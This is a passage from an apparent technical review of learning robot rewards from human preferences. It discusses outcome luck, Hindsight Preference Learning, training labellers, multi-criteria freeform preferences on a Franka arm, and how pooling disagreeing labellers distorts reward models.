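People may also be wrong about what the robot can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), researchers primed some participants to think differently about what a simulated self-driving car could do, then had participants compare videos of it. The priming significantly changed their preferences. With the plate arm, two people might want the same result but prefer different behaviour. Someone who thinks the arm can't recover from a tilted grip would want it to put the plate down and start again, while someone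 who thinks it can would call that a waste of time.

### Lucky outcomes

The two views of what people judge differ most clearly when luck is involved. Suppose letting go of the plate at five centimetres is equally likely to end in a neat landing, which earns a bonus, or a chip, which scores −10. Lowering it slowly scores 0. Letting go is then better on average if the bonus is 11 but worse if it is 9.

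A labeller who judges only outcomes and makes no mistakes ranks the neat landing first, the slow lowering second and the chip last in both cases. Because the labels are identical, no number of them can show which action is better. Knox and colleagues use a case like this to prove that error-free labels based on summed reward can fail to identify the best policy. Labels based on regret would identify it, because they depend on how good each action was and not on how it happened to turn out.

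But people may well judge by outcomes. Gao and colleagues assume they do, and try to correct for luck afterwards. In their example, a gamble leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time, while a safe action always leads to a neutral one. The labelled clips happen to show the gamble leading to the good state three times out of five. A standard reward model splits the credit for those successes between the gamble and the good state that followed, so it can score the gamble above the safe action.

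Their method, Hindsight Preference Learning, makes the reward for an action depend on what came next:

1. Train a network on the unlabelled recordings to compress the next few steps into a short list of numbers $z$, and to predict which lists are likely after each action.
2. Fit a reward model $\hat r(s, a, z)$ to the human labels.
3. For each recorded step, draw several likely futures and average the rewards.

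Letting go of a plate might earn a reward of 2 when the plate lands neatly and −1 when it chips. If only 10% of the recorded drops land neatly, the average reward is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.7$. The rewards come from labels that rate how good each outcome was, while the frequencies come from the much larger set of recordings.

Over 500 runs of the gambling example, the standard model scored the gamble above the safe action in almost half, and the new method consistently got the order right. Both methods fitted every label perfectly in every run, so checking them against the labels would have shown no difference. (The standard model's policy could still turn out well, because the bad state's low reward also counts against the gamble.)

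With human labels on four locomotion datasets, the method scored 90 on average, compared with 81 for Preference Transformer and 78 for a standard reward model. On human demonstrations of pen-turning, it scored 71, while the other two scored 14 or less. On a second pen dataset, it scored 33, barely more than the 31 from imitating the preferred clips.

One weakness is that the likely futures reflect the skill of whoever made the recordings. If clumsy operators usually fumbled the plate after a good grip, averaging over those futures lowers the grip's score. The regret model avoids this by assuming optimal behaviour after each action, but that requires working out what optimal behaviour is.

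### Training people to fit the formula

A lab can also keep the formula and try to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with the same kind of delivery game. They tried to push people's answers towards either summed reward or regret, and compared each group with a control group.

| Change | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
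|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's summed reward or regret | Clear | Clear |
| Teach people to calculate it | Clear | Clear |
| Teach it in one game, collect labels in another | Clear | None |
| Reword the question | Small | Not significant |

Showing the numbers requires knowing the true reward, so it is only a proof of concept. Teaching is practical, but the regret lessons didn't carry over to a new spaceship game. The team suspects fatigue, since those participants also reported more trouble concentrating. The control group's answers also already matched regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

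Rewording the question takes almost no effort. Compared with the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved answers slightly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them towards regret, but not by a statistically significant amount. With only nine people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Both rewordings still led to near-optimal policies more often than the neutral question did.

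One objection to training labellers is that their labels no longer measure what they wanted to say. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their training changes only how people express their values, not the values themselves. They could check the learned rewards because they had taught every participant the true reward. A lab that asks people what counts as careful behaviour has no true reward to compare against, so it can't tell whether training made people's answers clearer or replaced them with different ones.

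One of the study's own results supports the objection. People who were taught to judge by summed reward did so, and their answers fitted the formula better, but the reward models trained on those answers did worse than the ones trained on the control group's answers. The team attributes this to the difficulty of identifying the right reward with the formula. A person who counts only the reward inside the clip has to ignore useful information, such as a plate that is about to fall.

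The team's review of earlier work goes further, describing labels as survey measurements rather than readings of stable preferences, partly because annotators sometimes change their answers when they believe they are shaping a learning system. If so, any wording of the question, even the neutral one, influences the answers. A lab that releases a dataset should then include the exact question and annotator training, so that later users can choose a formula that matches them.

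The team also suggests collecting two sets of labels by asking two different questions. In their example, one set shows that winning a lottery is better than losing, and the other shows that buying the ticket was a bad idea.

### Several criteria in one answer

A person might prefer one placement for its speed and another for its gentleness. If a single label has to cover both qualities, it depends on which one happened to stand out to the labeller. Torne and colleagues met this problem with a real robot that had to move toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt the robot picked up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another it used the spatula but dropped the toast. Labellers struggled to say which attempt was better overall.

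Their method, Freeform Preference Learning, asks for a separate judgement on each quality:

1. A person watches two complete attempts side by side and marks the better one on each named quality, such as speed or hygiene.
2. A vision-language model with four billion parameters learns to score an attempt on a quality that it receives as text.
3. The policy, a large pre-trained vision-language-action model, learns to imitate all the attempts, good and bad, with their scores written into its instruction.
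4. When the robot is at work, the operator writes the desired scores into the instruction.

The training instruction for a quick but unhygienic attempt might include "speed: 0.5" and "hygiene: −2.1", where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The reward model applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each quality separately.

For the toast task, labellers made over 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs, or about five per pair. They were free to choose what to judge and used 41 names for it, many of them synonyms such as "speed" and "fast". The researchers grouped these names into six topics. Plating quality, hygiene and speed each came up nearly 290 times, so the labellers largely agreed on what was worth judging.

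Only the toast labellers named their own qualities. For the other three real-robot tasks, the researchers fixed the list in advance. (The account is inconsistent about folding shorts, where it also describes labellers writing their own criteria and moving on from whether a fold happened to wrinkles and alignment.)

The next table shows success rates on a real Franka arm, with 20 trials per method and task.

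| Method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitation, plus successful new attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preference, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preference, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform preferences | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

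The 38-percentage-point improvement is over imitation with successful new attempts, which uses no preferences. The lead over overall preferences is 41 points, even though the "more pairs" version had roughly as many labels on most tasks. On the toast task, overall preferences did worse than plain imitation.

The cube task inflates the average somewhat. It tests whether an operator can tell the robot which of three bowls to use, and a policy with a single overall score cannot receive that instruction. Without the cube task, freeform preferences average 73% and imitation with successful new attempts averages 40%, which is still a large gap. Success labels also leave out how carefully a task is done. In the table-setting task, robots trained on these labels learned where the plates go but often dropped them instead of setting them down carefully.

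This was repeated-batch learning, so the gain did not come from purely offline learning. The robot made 128 new attempts for the toast, 130 for the shorts and 270 for the table, on top of 100 to 148 demonstrations per task. The cube task had 400 new attempts and no demonstrations. The new attempts alone can't explain the gain, since the second row of the results table also benefited from them, but the results don't show how well the method would do with only the original recordings.

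In a simulated task of putting two objects in the right boxes, freeform preferences led to 84% success and overall preferences to 79%, a difference well within the error margins. When the team averaged the freeform scores into one number and used it to weight imitation, success fell to 18%. These results suggest that, on this task, including scores in the policy's input mattered much more than having several of them.

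Separate scores helped more when the robot had to combine qualities. In another simulated task, the recordings showed fast placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. The freeform policy learned to place objects quickly on the right peg, taking about 253 steps compared with over 390 for overall preferences. An operator could also make the robot use the left peg under the same policy by changing the requested scores.

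Each freeform label took a little over half as long as an overall preference, because labellers give several labels per viewing, but a pair with five labels takes about 2.7 times as long. The method also leaves the operator, rather than the labellers, to decide how to weigh hygiene against speed. The operator can at least see that decision and change it. The method can't account for a quality that nobody named, and a lab that has only overall labels can't split them into separate qualities afterwards.

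### Labellers who disagree with each other

The same difficulty arises when each labeller has one clear criterion but the criteria differ between labellers. Suppose 60% of labellers always prefer gentle placements and 40% always prefer fast ones. The pooled labels imply a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, as if everyone slightly preferred gentleness. A policy that maximises this reward will be gentle every time, and the reward model contains no record that 40% of labellers always preferred fast placements.

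Pooling different people's labels can also make strong opinions look like indifference. Suppose three people rank a gentle, a fast and a quiet placement from best to worst. The first ranks them gentle, fast, quiet; the second fast, quiet, gentle; and the third quiet, gentle, fast. Gentle then beats fast, fast beats quiet, and quiet beats gentle, each by two votes to one, so the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are equal for all three.

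Annotators who supply more labels have more influence on the reward model. If one annotator who strongly prefers speed supplies half the labels, that person's preferences carry as much weight in training as everyone else's combined.

Tools for removing random errors can make systematic errors worse. A filter that drops labels with a high loss will tend to drop those from a minority of labellers who consistently disagree with the rest, and so will a check that discards labellers who disagree with the researchers' own answers. The remaining data then show more agreement than there was among the labellers.

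*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, recommends choosing which people to ask as well as which comparisons to show them. A lab with a fixed dataset can no longer make those choices, but it can still look for disagreement if the dataset records who gave each answer and includes some questions that the same person answered twice. In the example with the 60% and the 40%, two people chosen at random agree on 52% of pairs. They would also agree on 52% if everyone wanted gentleness and 40% of answers were random flips. But when the same person judges a pair twice, the two answers always match if the disagreement is real, and match only 52% of the time if the flips are random.
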